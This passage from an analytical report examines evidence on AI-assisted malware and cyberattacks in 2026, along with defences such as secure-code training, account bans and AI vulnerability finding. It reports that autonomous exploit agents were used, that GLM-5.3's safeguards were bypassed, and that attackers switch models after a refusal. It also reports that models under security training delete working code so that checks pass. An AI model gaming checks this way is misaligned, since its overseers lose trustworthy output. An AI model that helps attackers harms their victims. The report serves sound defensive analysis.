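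A program can also contain an AI feature that does nothing. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarizes an earlier Unit 42 study of an information stealer whose connection to GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't work. Unit 42 called this "AI theater".

### Unit 42's 405 samples

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines 405 different files from Palo Alto Networks' own analysis service, published research, and VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Unit 42 deliberately included all three kinds of AI connection. It then looked for the files in records from its customers' networks and endpoints (devices such as laptops and servers).

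Only 12 of the 405 files, or 3%, appeared on endpoints, and about 15 to 20 appeared in the network records. Unit 42 sorted the rest into three groups but did not publish a count for each.

The largest group was demonstrations and research code. Some of these programs could attack only the machine they were on or a private network, and some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money. Another group came from companies that were testing their own defenses and often uploaded the same file several times during office hours. The last group was ordinary malware with an AI brand, which Unit 42 considers a real threat to anyone who downloads it.

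The 12 files that reached customers belong to five families:

| Family | Files | What it did | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | 8 | Ransomware | Several research teams think that a model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | Posed as a recipe app and gave attackers access | Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application" |
| Oyster | 1 | Posed as a Dropbox installer and gave attackers access | Unit 42 says that attackers use AI to write installers like this one |
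| Rhadamanthys | 1 | Stole information | An earlier stage of the attack involved AI |
| Fake part of a Chinese security program | 1 | Kept itself installed on the victim's machine | It arrived alongside files with AI branding |

Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec files, but its list has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.

The table contains little malware that a model clearly wrote. FunkSec is the strongest case, and its eight files are versions of one program. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. It is unclear what Recipe Lister had to do with AI, since a recipe app is not an obvious way to exploit an AI brand.

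### What the 3% figure measures

Unit 42 published the study on August 25, 2026, but its endpoint records cover December 2024 to June 2025, and its network records cover June 2024 to June 2025. Both sets end about five months before work on VoidLink began. The study is therefore good evidence about early 2025 but weak evidence about the summer of 2026.

The gap could also have lowered the percentage. Unit 42 does not give the dates of most of the 405 files, and any that first appeared after June 2025 could not have been in the records. If 200 of the files appeared after that date, the 12 would be out of the remaining 205, or about 6%.

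Unit 42 identified each file by its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes, so a search by hash finds only exact copies. Malware authors often release slightly different versions of the same program, so other versions from the same family could have reached many customers even if the one in Unit 42's collection did not.

The study also does not compare AI-connected malware with conventional malware. Public collections contain far more files than any one company's customers will encounter. If 3% of conventional samples also turned up on these endpoints, AI-connected malware would be no less successful than the rest.

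The headline of Kovacs (2026), *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, goes further than Unit 42's data. Unit 42 did not compare success rates, and its evidence on speed is that FunkSec's developer built seven versions in six days. Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign of help from a model, but a programmer can easily make a few changes and rebuild a program several times in a week without one.

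Unit 42 also reports that its company's products blocked every file that would otherwise have reached a customer, using the same methods that stop conventional malware. This seems plausible, since ransomware has to lock files whether a person or a model wrote it. However, the company is evaluating its own products, and someone had already identified all 405 files.

### Kaspersky's larger numbers

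The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 92,000 attacks between January and early May 2026 in which malware or unwanted software posed as an AI product. Fake versions of ChatGPT accounted for 49%, and Claude and Gemini for 18% each. Kaspersky's *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* reports more than 33,300 such attacks on small and medium-sized businesses alone from January to April, almost five times as many as in the same months of 2025.

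These numbers can't be compared directly with Unit 42's 12 because Kaspersky counted every detection, while Unit 42 counted each file once. One file that reaches a thousand computers can add a thousand to Kaspersky's total. Recipe Lister, one of Unit 42's 12 files, appeared at more than 50 organizations and set off more than 9,600 alerts.

Kaspersky's counts also cover only software that uses an AI brand, and they include unwanted programs that may be more of a nuisance than an attack. They show that AI names have become popular bait, but they don't measure how much malware models write. The fivefold rise may partly reflect the growing number of people looking for AI tools to download.

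In the first months of 2026, Kaspersky also found more than 15,000 different malware samples that posed as AI agents, so Unit 42's 405 files can only be a small part of the AI-connected malware in circulation. The share of test code among those files may depend heavily on where Unit 42 looked. Published research and VirusTotal are likely places to find demonstrations, while Kaspersky's detections come from its customers' devices.

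Kaspersky is less specific about malware that models help to write. In July 2026 it stated that models can generate substantial parts of a malicious program. It named FunkSec and a 2025 campaign called RevengeHotels as examples but gave no count. FunkSec is also Unit 42's main example, so the two companies' agreement rests partly on the same case. Kaspersky was cautious about Arkanix, a password stealer whose operators ran a referral program for customers. Paganini's *Arkanix Stealer* quotes Kaspersky's finding of "probable traces" of help from a model, which might have greatly reduced development costs.

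### Whether AI malware is mostly test code

Unit 42 concludes that AI has made malware easier to create but has not yet helped authors get it past a defended company's security. Arctic Wolf's much larger collection offers some support for this. Arctic Wolf could tie only 1.4% of its files, or about 310, to known criminal groups or targeted attacks. It attributes the great majority to unknown or less skilled authors, and some of the programs could never have run.

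Both collections are limited because they include only files with a recognizable connection to AI. A beginner who pastes in a chatbot's answer, emojis included, is easy to spot, but a professional who edits the code, compiles it and removes the traces probably isn't. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) makes this argument and notes that nothing in VoidLink itself had revealed the use of AI. It recommends that analysts assume AI involvement by default.

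VoidLink is good evidence that analysts can fail to recognize sophisticated AI-written malware, but much weaker evidence that such malware is already doing widespread harm. Check Point found it at an early stage, before anyone had used it against victims, so by Unit 42's standards it would have counted at that point as another sample that had not reached a customer.

It's unclear how many AI-written malware programs lack these signs, because human-written programs lack them too. There may be quite a few, since two-thirds of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude to develop malware, and most of that code would presumably be hard to recognize as AI-written once the users had finished working on it. But the study doesn't show how much of the code reached a victim.

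The trend in Arctic Wolf's data is unclear for the same reason. The monthly number of files with signs of AI authorship stayed between about 1,300 and 2,500 from March 2025 to February 2026, with no steady rise, although models improved a great deal over that year. Attackers may not have increased their use of models, or they may have used them more but left fewer signs. Arctic Wolf links an initial surge to the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, but its figures start in February, so they can't be compared with the months before the release.

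The argument about hidden malware weakens Unit 42's claim that existing defenses work less. Security software can block a program for locking files or stealing passwords without identifying its author, so these products may already be stopping AI-written malware that has been taken for conventional malware. Arctic Wolf reached a similar conclusion from laboratory tests of its own products. It also found that 39% of its files had escaped every signature-based antivirus program, the kind that looks for known malicious code, when it collected them. Some of those files may have been new malware, and others harmless programs that matched a rule by accident.

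More recent assessments suggest that the use of AI in real attacks has grown since Unit 42's records ended. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of 2026, though most of the activity still added to existing methods. Robert McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at Trend Micro, says state-backed hackers now use models to revise their malware much as software companies update their products (Trend Micro, 2026). If he is right, their programs are closer to VoidLink than to the test code in public collections, and analysts may have to rely on the attackers' mistakes to learn how models were used.

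## Investigated attacks and court cases

Investigators who respond to a break-in can examine the victim's logs, the programs the attacker left behind, and sometimes the attacker's own server. They can therefore connect AI use with actual harm, which is rarely possible from a malware sample alone. But logs record commands, not whether a person or a model thought of them, so investigators often have to guess how the two divided the work.

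### A network survey script

On June 3, 2026, an intruder used a stolen login to enter a company's Windows server and ran a script that mapped the network. The script listed the company's user accounts, computers and groups in spreadsheets and a neat report, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). An intruder can use such a map to decide which accounts and machines to attack next. The intruder then took data out through ordinary cloud services.

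The security company Huntress investigated the intrusion. Its report, *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, explains that an analyst could rebuild the whole script because the server had logged the text as it ran. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", where AD is Active Directory, the Windows system for managing accounts. It also contained a placeholder server name and several backup methods for the same job. Paganini (2026), in *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, reports that the intruder almost certainly kept prompting a model until the script worked. The evidence of AI use is good but indirect, because nobody recovered a conversation with a chatbot.

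Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* presents the case as an example of AI letting even mediocre attackers make their own tools. That may be right, since a good programmer would probably have removed the placeholder. But a capable intruder in a hurry might also have left it in, and Huntress could judge the person's abilities only from the script and the commands.

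The model probably didn't help the intruder much. The intruder obtained the login, brought the tools and removed the data without any known help from AI. Ready-made programs for mapping a Windows network have existed for years, and this intruder used one to look for shared folders. A custom script has the advantage that antivirus software has no record of it, but Huntress called this one aggressive and noisy, so a company that watches for unusual behavior could have noticed it.

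### A zero-day that criminals planned to use widely

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. Established criminals had teamed up to plan attacks on many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. An attacker with a valid password could use the flaw to skip the second step of a login, such as entering a code sent to a phone. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before it started, so the case has no known victims.

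Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence is stronger that a model helped write the exploit, which contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score, both familiar signs of AI authorship. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script.

Google's argument that the criminals used AI to find the flaw is based on the type of flaw. The tool's programmers had written an exception that contradicted their own rule about the second login step. Conventional scanners tend to miss this kind of mistake because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of input. A language model can compare what the programmers apparently intended with what they wrote, so it could plausibly have found the flaw, but a careful human reader could have found it too. Google did not think the criminals had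 used its own model, Gemini, so it presumably had no record of their requests that could show how they found the flaw.

### An attack on an internet provider

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, December 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of an attack on an internet provider that the company did not name. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker was searching subscriber records, which included names, addresses and telephone numbers, about seven minutes after the first command that investigators could recover. It also reports that the attacker put remote-control programs on three more servers within 13 minutes.

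Microsoft connected the attack to AI because the provider's compromised machines were communicating with an internet address that also hosted the control page of CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform made for authorized penetration testing. This is strong evidence that the attacker had the platform. But Microsoft cautioned that it does not show how the attacker carried out each action, or how the operator and the AI divided the work.

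The attacker's response to failure is a better clue than speed to whether an agent carried out the attack, because an ordinary script can also run quickly. The attacker changed the account or the settings when a login failed, and found another route within minutes when the servers could not connect directly to an outside machine. Several of these tasks ran at the same time. An agent works like this, but so might a few experienced people with prepared tools. The seven minutes also exclude any time the attacker spent finding a way in.

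ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft did not call the attack fully autonomous. Microsoft had seen the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. Seeing these habits in eight intrusions makes it less likely that one unusually quick person was responsible, though the same team could have carried out all eight.

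The attacker got in through a custom-built web application, so there was probably no public fix for the provider to install. ThreatBook, which owns CyberStrikeAI, discontinued the tool in November because attackers were abusing it. By then, the attacker had been replacing it with a modified version of ARTEX, another AI testing tool.

### Exploits written from patches

Google found clearer evidence of automation on a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the system on that server, which the group called exploit_agent. exploit_agent connected several agents to commercial models and to models on the attacker's own machines. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix, identified the flaw the fix had removed, wrote an exploit and ran it against systems that might not have the fix yet.

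The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. One script removed rival attackers' access. The victims' data suggested that the attackers were particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked.

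*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack without human involvement at any stage. The sentence quoted from Google's report makes a narrower claim, that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" for the first time. Someone still had to build the system, connect it to the models and decide what it should look for. The scripts and stolen data also don't show whether an agent or a person carried out the later stages. A comment in the settings called the system a pilot (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), so it may have been at an early stage.

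The word "first" also needs qualification. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, though during an evaluation rather than for a criminal. Google learned about exploit_agent from a server that its operator had failed to secure, so a more careful attacker could have run a similar system months earlier without anyone noticing.

Still, automation seems to have advanced quickly. In September, Google described a criminal who planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours, using an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and prepared instructions for the agents (summarized in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). At that time, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

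Other attackers used publicly available AI tools for parts of their intrusions. Google saw one such tool in an attack on the American aerospace sector, and another in scans of organizations across Asia. Markovic reports that the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13, and that attackers had been using it against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. These tools leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect, but Google expects them to become stealthier.

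### Why known vulnerabilities matter

Attackers can learn where a flaw was from its published fix, but writing an exploit from the fix used to take a skilled person a long time. If a model can do it in hours, attackers can attack many systems before their owners install the update.

According to Riley, Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to work from a fix than to look for zero-days. A fix might change 50 lines in a program of a million lines, so a model has far less to read. The attacker also knows that there was a flaw to find, whereas a search for a zero-day may find nothing.

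Two pairs of vulnerabilities from the second half of 2026 show the pace. One pair was in PaperCut, software that organizations use to manage their printers. The other, which journalists called PHP2Shell, was in the programming language PHP.

| Event | Time since the announcement or fix |
|---|---|
| Researchers using models had working PaperCut exploits | Within a day |
| An attack campaign exploited PaperCut at hundreds of organizations | Four days |
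| Hundreds of supposed PHP exploits appeared online | Within days |
| Journalists reported a PHP2Shell breach of a network linked to the U.S. government | One week |

GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, tracked the PaperCut campaign. In one case, the attackers gained control of an organization's whole Windows network within minutes of getting in. The role of AI is less certain than the timing, because Riley reports only that the attackers are believed to have used models to write the exploits. Huntress and other researchers had shown that this was possible, but attackers were already exploiting the flaws before the announcement, so the campaign could have reused an existing exploit.

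The PHP attacks also seem to have involved AI. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes an AI-assisted exploit to a suspected China-linked attacker who took full control of 25 servers. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) instead counts 24 compromised firewalls, with targets in four countries. In a separate attack through the same flaws, intruders got password data from a European government body. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions signs that these intruders had used an agent.

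A calculation shows why a few days matter. Suppose 10,000 organizations use a program, and every two weeks half of those still without the fix install it. The number still exposed after t days is 10,000 × 0.5^(t/14).

| Exploit ready after | Organizations still exposed |
|---|---|
| 28 days | 2,500 |
| 4 days | About 8,200 |
| 1 day | About 9,500 |

In this example, an attacker who needs four days instead of four weeks can reach more than three times as many victims. Going from four days to one adds only another 16%. Attackers therefore benefit mostly from getting ahead of the updates that users install in the first few weeks, and an exploit written in an hour is hardly more dangerous than one written in a day. However, a defender who normally installs fixes within two days is usually protected against an exploit that takes four days to write, but not against one that takes a day.

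Attackers have reason to choose programs with many users when an exploit takes an expert a week to write. They can also target obscure programs if a model needs only an hour, including programs whose owners have never had to worry about a quick attack. Google reported in May that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze different published vulnerabilities and test demonstration exploits. Google thought it would be impractical to build such a collection of exploits without AI.

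Attackers can also try many targets. Cisco Talos tracked a Chinese-speaking criminal group that used AI-assisted methods to break into web servers in order to steal data and manipulate search results. CyberInsider reports that the group relied partly on publicly available exploits and that its exposed server contained a list of about 170,000 target web addresses. Even if the attacks worked on only 0.6% of them, the success rate of the password thief whose prompts Talos recovered, the group would have had about 1,000 victims. In *UAT-10147 deploys Spectre, a cross-platform implant with Linux rootkit and BYOVD capabilities*, Talos also suspects that a model helped write part of the group's Linux malware.

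Many AI-written exploits don't work. Otto reports that most of the supposed exploits for the PHP flaws didn't work and probably came from models. Defenders still have to spend time checking them, and an attacker who can test exploits automatically needs only one that works.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". That agrees with the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would shorten the time between a flaw's announcement and its exploitation. It also means that installing fixes promptly still works as a defense. An organization that installed the PHP fix in time was safe from exploits for those flaws, whether a person or a model wrote them.

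However, installing updates promptly would not have helped against every attack. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These figures don't record whether attackers used AI, and August may be an exception. But if the rise continues, more victims will be attacked before a fix is available. Organizations probably also have more fixes to install, since Markovic reports that the number of disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August.

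### How many attacks have involved AI

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset, offers a rough idea of how many such cases investigators and journalists have found. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026. Its compilers include an operation if a model provider, security company, government or news outlet has published it and AI use is either stated or credibly suspected. They then grade the evidence:

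| Grade | Reports | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The provider, victim, government or main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as provider records or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible company or agency infers AI use from traces such as comments in the code |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim |

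The grade applies to the use of AI, not to the harm. Several confirmed entries from 2024, for example, concern state-backed groups that used ChatGPT. The 289 reports also cover much more than AI-written malware and exploits. One confirmed entry is a fake video call at the engineering company Arup, and many others involve cloned voices or romance scams.

Independent confirmation is fairly rare. Of the 289 reports, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have only one, and 31 come only from another incident database.

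The number of reports has grown quickly:

| Year | Reports | AI did a substantial part of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, two and a half times as many as in 2025. But the dataset's compilers emphasize that it counts what people published. Suppose attackers used AI in 1,000 operations in each of two years, and investigators wrote up 8% the first year and 20% the second. The dataset would grow from 80 to 200 without any change in what attackers did. Investigators have good reasons to write up more of these cases now, since they know which signs to look for and AI attacks attract readers.

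The last column is somewhat more informative. The share of reports in which AI did much of the work rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. If investigators had only published more reports of every kind, the total would have risen but this share would have stayed about the same. They may prefer to publish the most automated attacks, which could explain part of the increase but seems unlikely to explain all of it, since capable agents and free attack tools built around them became widely available over the same period.

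The compilers judged that AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of the 289 reports. Google announced its first fully automated case one day before the dataset's November 17 update, so the compilers must have used a looser definition or counted cases that Google's analysts had not seen or accepted.

### What a court can establish

Security companies usually don't know who the attacker is, so they infer skill from the tools and intent from the targets. Police can question a suspect and seize their devices, and a court can hear evidence about what the suspect knew and wanted.

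In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted a 25-year-old man of creating malware with generative AI and gave him a suspended sentence of three years in prison. Japanese newspapers reported that he had no background in information technology. In 2023, he had asked several chatbots for information and combined their answers into a program designed to lock files and demand a ransom. He told police he had wanted to make money from ransomware, but they found no victims.

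The Japanese case resembles the one Europol described when it warned about would-be criminals with little technical knowledge, and it happened at about the same time. It is better evidence of low skill and bad intent than the script Huntress recovered. But creating a computer virus for malicious use is a crime in Japan even if nobody uses it, so the court could convict the defendant without deciding whether the program would have worked against a defended company, or whether he could have bought or copied ransomware instead. Measuring uplift would require answering the second question.

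*AI Hacking Incidents* lists two other Japanese cases but grades the use of AI in both as only suspected. According to reports from early 2025, teenagers used programs made with generative AI against the phone company Rakuten Mobile and against Kaikatsu Frontier, which runs internet cafés. A prosecutor in such a case mainly has to prove that the defendant broke into a system, and may have little reason to establish which parts of the program came from a chatbot.

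Courts are also slow. The Tokyo court sentenced the man about a year and a half after he made his program, so trials of people who used the agents of 2026 may not produce much evidence before 2028. Police first have to identify a suspect in a country where they can arrest them, and Google has not publicly identified the operator of exploit_agent.

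## Tests of measures meant to reduce the risk

Developers can reduce flaws in the code that models write by changing the training data, the rewards, the instructions, or the checks on code before release. These measures don't stop criminals who ask a model for ransomware. Providers counter malicious requests with monitoring, account bans and vetted access. Defenders counter attacks on known vulnerabilities by using models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Researchers have tested the measures against vulnerable code in controlled experiments, but most evidence on the other measures comes from the companies that run them and from their critics.

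### Training models to write safer code

Cleaning the training data is one of the best-supported measures. In an experiment by Improta and colleagues, it cut security problems by almost half with little loss of programming ability. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on a large commercial model.

Other techniques act on a model that has already learned to program. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) compared four of them from 2023 and 2024. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model further on secure and vulnerable code. CodeGuard+ adds security advice to the request and steers the model toward secure code as it picks each fragment. PromSec scans the finished code for vulnerabilities, has a second AI system repair it, turns the repaired version into a new request, and repeats this until the scan finds none.

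Most earlier studies had tested whether code was secure on one set of tasks and whether it worked on another, so a technique could score well on both without producing many programs that were both secure and working. Dai and colleagues measured both on the same programs, using two sets of more than 1,000 tasks each. The techniques often improved security scores but broke programs that had worked. For example, PromSec made GPT-3.5's code safer, but the share of programs that were both secure and working fell from 32% to 24% on one set. For GPT-4o it made no significant difference.

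To find out why, the researchers read 183 programs by a small DeepSeek model that had worked without the techniques and failed with them:

| Technique | Broken programs examined | Share in which the risky code was simply gone |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

In one task, the model had to create files in a folder. It normally wrote a working program with a path traversal flaw. With CodeGuard+, it wrote the opening lines and a function that did nothing, which passes any security check.

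A program that fails a single test counts as broken, which may be too strict, since a programmer could often repair it quickly. Dai and colleagues therefore also used a score that gives secure programs partial credit for the tests they pass. PromSec still lowered GPT-3.5's score from 0.44 to 0.38. But the models in this comparison were small or old, and the techniques might do less damage to current ones.

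Some newer methods avoid much of the damage. *RESCUE* (2025) describes a system that looks up security guidance relevant to each task and gives it to the model. With this system, models produced secure, working code 4.8 percentage points more often on average than with the next-best method, and they stayed about as good at ordinary programming. One competing method had a higher security rate but produced the fewest working programs, the same problem Dai and colleagues had found. Another method that looked up security information in a more conventional way brought no significant improvement, so the choice of guidance seems to matter.

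Developers can also reward secure code during training, but a badly designed reward could encourage a model to delete things. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used a reward of the form

R = αF + βS,

where F measures how well the program works, S measures its security, and α and β are weights. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and both weights are 0.5. An empty program scores 0.5 because it has no flaws, which is as much as a program that works perfectly but has a serious vulnerability. Multiplying F by S would give both programs 0. But then a beginner model would earn almost nothing for its early attempts and have little to learn from. Sijwali and Saha kept the sum and gave partial credit for programs that at least ran. Their scanner found no flaws in the small final test, so the experiment can't show whether the security reward worked.

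Quan and colleagues used rewards that reduced vulnerabilities, and they reported that overall code quality also improved. If this result holds in larger models, the trade-off between security and working code is avoidable.

### Instructions and automatic review

Asking a model for secure code takes almost no effort, but the benefit varies widely. The request barely helped the models in *Broken by Default*, but it nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure, working code in the test by Wu and colleagues. Newer models may make better use of the instruction, although the two tests also used very different tasks.

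Automatic review before release can catch remaining flaws, but it also misses some and raises false alarms. When Dai and colleagues checked 44 programs by hand, they found that each of three static analysis tools had missed flaws in 12 to 19 of them, and that two language models had raised false alarms nearly half the time. In one false alarm, a model flagged a program for leaking private information into its activity log, though the program didn't keep a log.

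Current models are better reviewers than those two, which date from 2024, but people still have to do a lot of filtering. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

### Monitoring, bans and vetted access

Providers regularly publish how many accounts they banned, which shows that they are looking for misuse but not that the bans reduced it. To find out, someone would have to follow banned users and see whether they gave up, opened new accounts, or went elsewhere. No provider seems to have published such a study.

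Some users respond to a refusal or loss of access by switching to another model or key. The Spanish-speaking attacker whose prompts Cisco Talos recovered switched to a model without safeguards after a refusal, and resellers of stolen Claude keys replace each key when it stops working. People who give up leave much less evidence, so these cases can't show what share of users a ban stops.

A ban can reduce harm even if most users get around it. Suppose 100 attackers each break into ten organizations a year with a leading model, and could break into six with a weaker model that anyone can download. If 20 of them give up after a ban and 80 switch to the weaker model, the total falls from 1,000 break-ins to 480. If the downloadable model were as good as the leading one, the total would fall only to 800.

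Open-weight models can quickly catch up with a restricted one. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released an open-weight model with similar abilities. In one comparison, reported by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference could easily be due to chance.

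Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they were comparing a competitor's product with their own company's. Even strong safeguards would give limited protection on a model that people can download and alter.

According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. This is some reason to doubt the most alarming predictions. However, attackers' use of a downloaded model is hard to detect, and a month is a short time to carry out, discover and investigate an attack.

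Vetted access should make safeguards less of an obstacle for legitimate defenders. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, removes some restrictions for approved security professionals. But the company's updates in May and November 2026 don't include how many people applied, how many it rejected, or how long they waited. Approval is also of little use unless it comes before an emergency. In the middle of an investigation, Hugging Face's staff had to use an open-weight model instead, so unrestricted models help defenders as well as attackers.

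### Finding and repairing flaws with AI

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of whether defenders can use a head start. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

By November 2, the open-source effort looked like this, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026):

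| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside experts reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed flaws that the experts judged valid | 6,009 |
| Entries marked as reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Entries marked as fixed | 217 |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's public ledger of findings, which is separate from its dashboard. Experts had not reviewed some of the reported flaws because certain maintainers asked to receive all findings.

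VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, calls Glasswing's result "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The total of 217 fixes is about 0.6% of all findings, but that comparison is rather harsh, since maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them.

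The ledger also seems to omit many fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that it listed 202 fixes in September, when Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later count of 629 confirmed fixes among the 5,087 reported flaws, a fairer but still low rate of about 12%.

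Critics also doubt the quality of the findings. The experts judged 94% of the flaws they reviewed to be valid, but about 1,650 ledger entries are duplicates. Both figures can be correct because a duplicate may be a real flaw that someone else had already reported, though a repeat report is of little use to a maintainer.

The results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are harder to reconcile with the 94%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that maintainer Daniel Stenberg reviewed 34 of Anthropic's findings, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The other nine were still awaiting a decision. People have searched curl's code for flaws for decades, so good findings may be unusually scarce there. Maintainers of other projects also considered the flaws less serious than Claude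 did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%.

The main bottleneck is the time people need to check findings and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company can't check findings as fast as its models produce them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed time to write fixes. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported to them. If the average covers only completed fixes, it is too low because it leaves out the slowest ones.

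Organizations that control their own code have fixed flaws faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Companies using a Claude scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These counts don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

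Models can also write fixes, but people have to check them. Keith Hoodlet, who coauthored a study of AI-written security patches, was interviewed on the Open Source Security podcast in an episode titled *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). A failed patch can be worse than none if the maintainer believes it fixed the problem.

### Why discovery doesn't help without installation

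A finished fix may not reach users. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that programmers added to a project's main code but not to the versions people run. Once a fix is in a release, each system's owner still has to install it.

System owners are often slow to patch flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that Moody's, the credit rating company, found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for others. The data are from February 2026, so the pace may have changed since. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, cites Verizon's finding that organizations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws detected on their systems that the U.S. government lists as under attack, and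 were taking longer than before.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that at 1,293 companies, 86% to 97% of unfixed serious flaws were more than 90 days old. This third figure sounds worse than it is, because a company can fix most flaws quickly and still have mostly old ones left. If a company learned of ten flaws a month, fixed nine within a week and never fixed the tenth, about 87% of its unfixed flaws would be over 90 days old after three years.

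The security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited serious flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026, according to *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026). Another Rapid7 figure appears in the title of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. If owners install fixes at a steady rate with a median of 87 days, about 98% of systems are still exposed after three days and 95% after a week.

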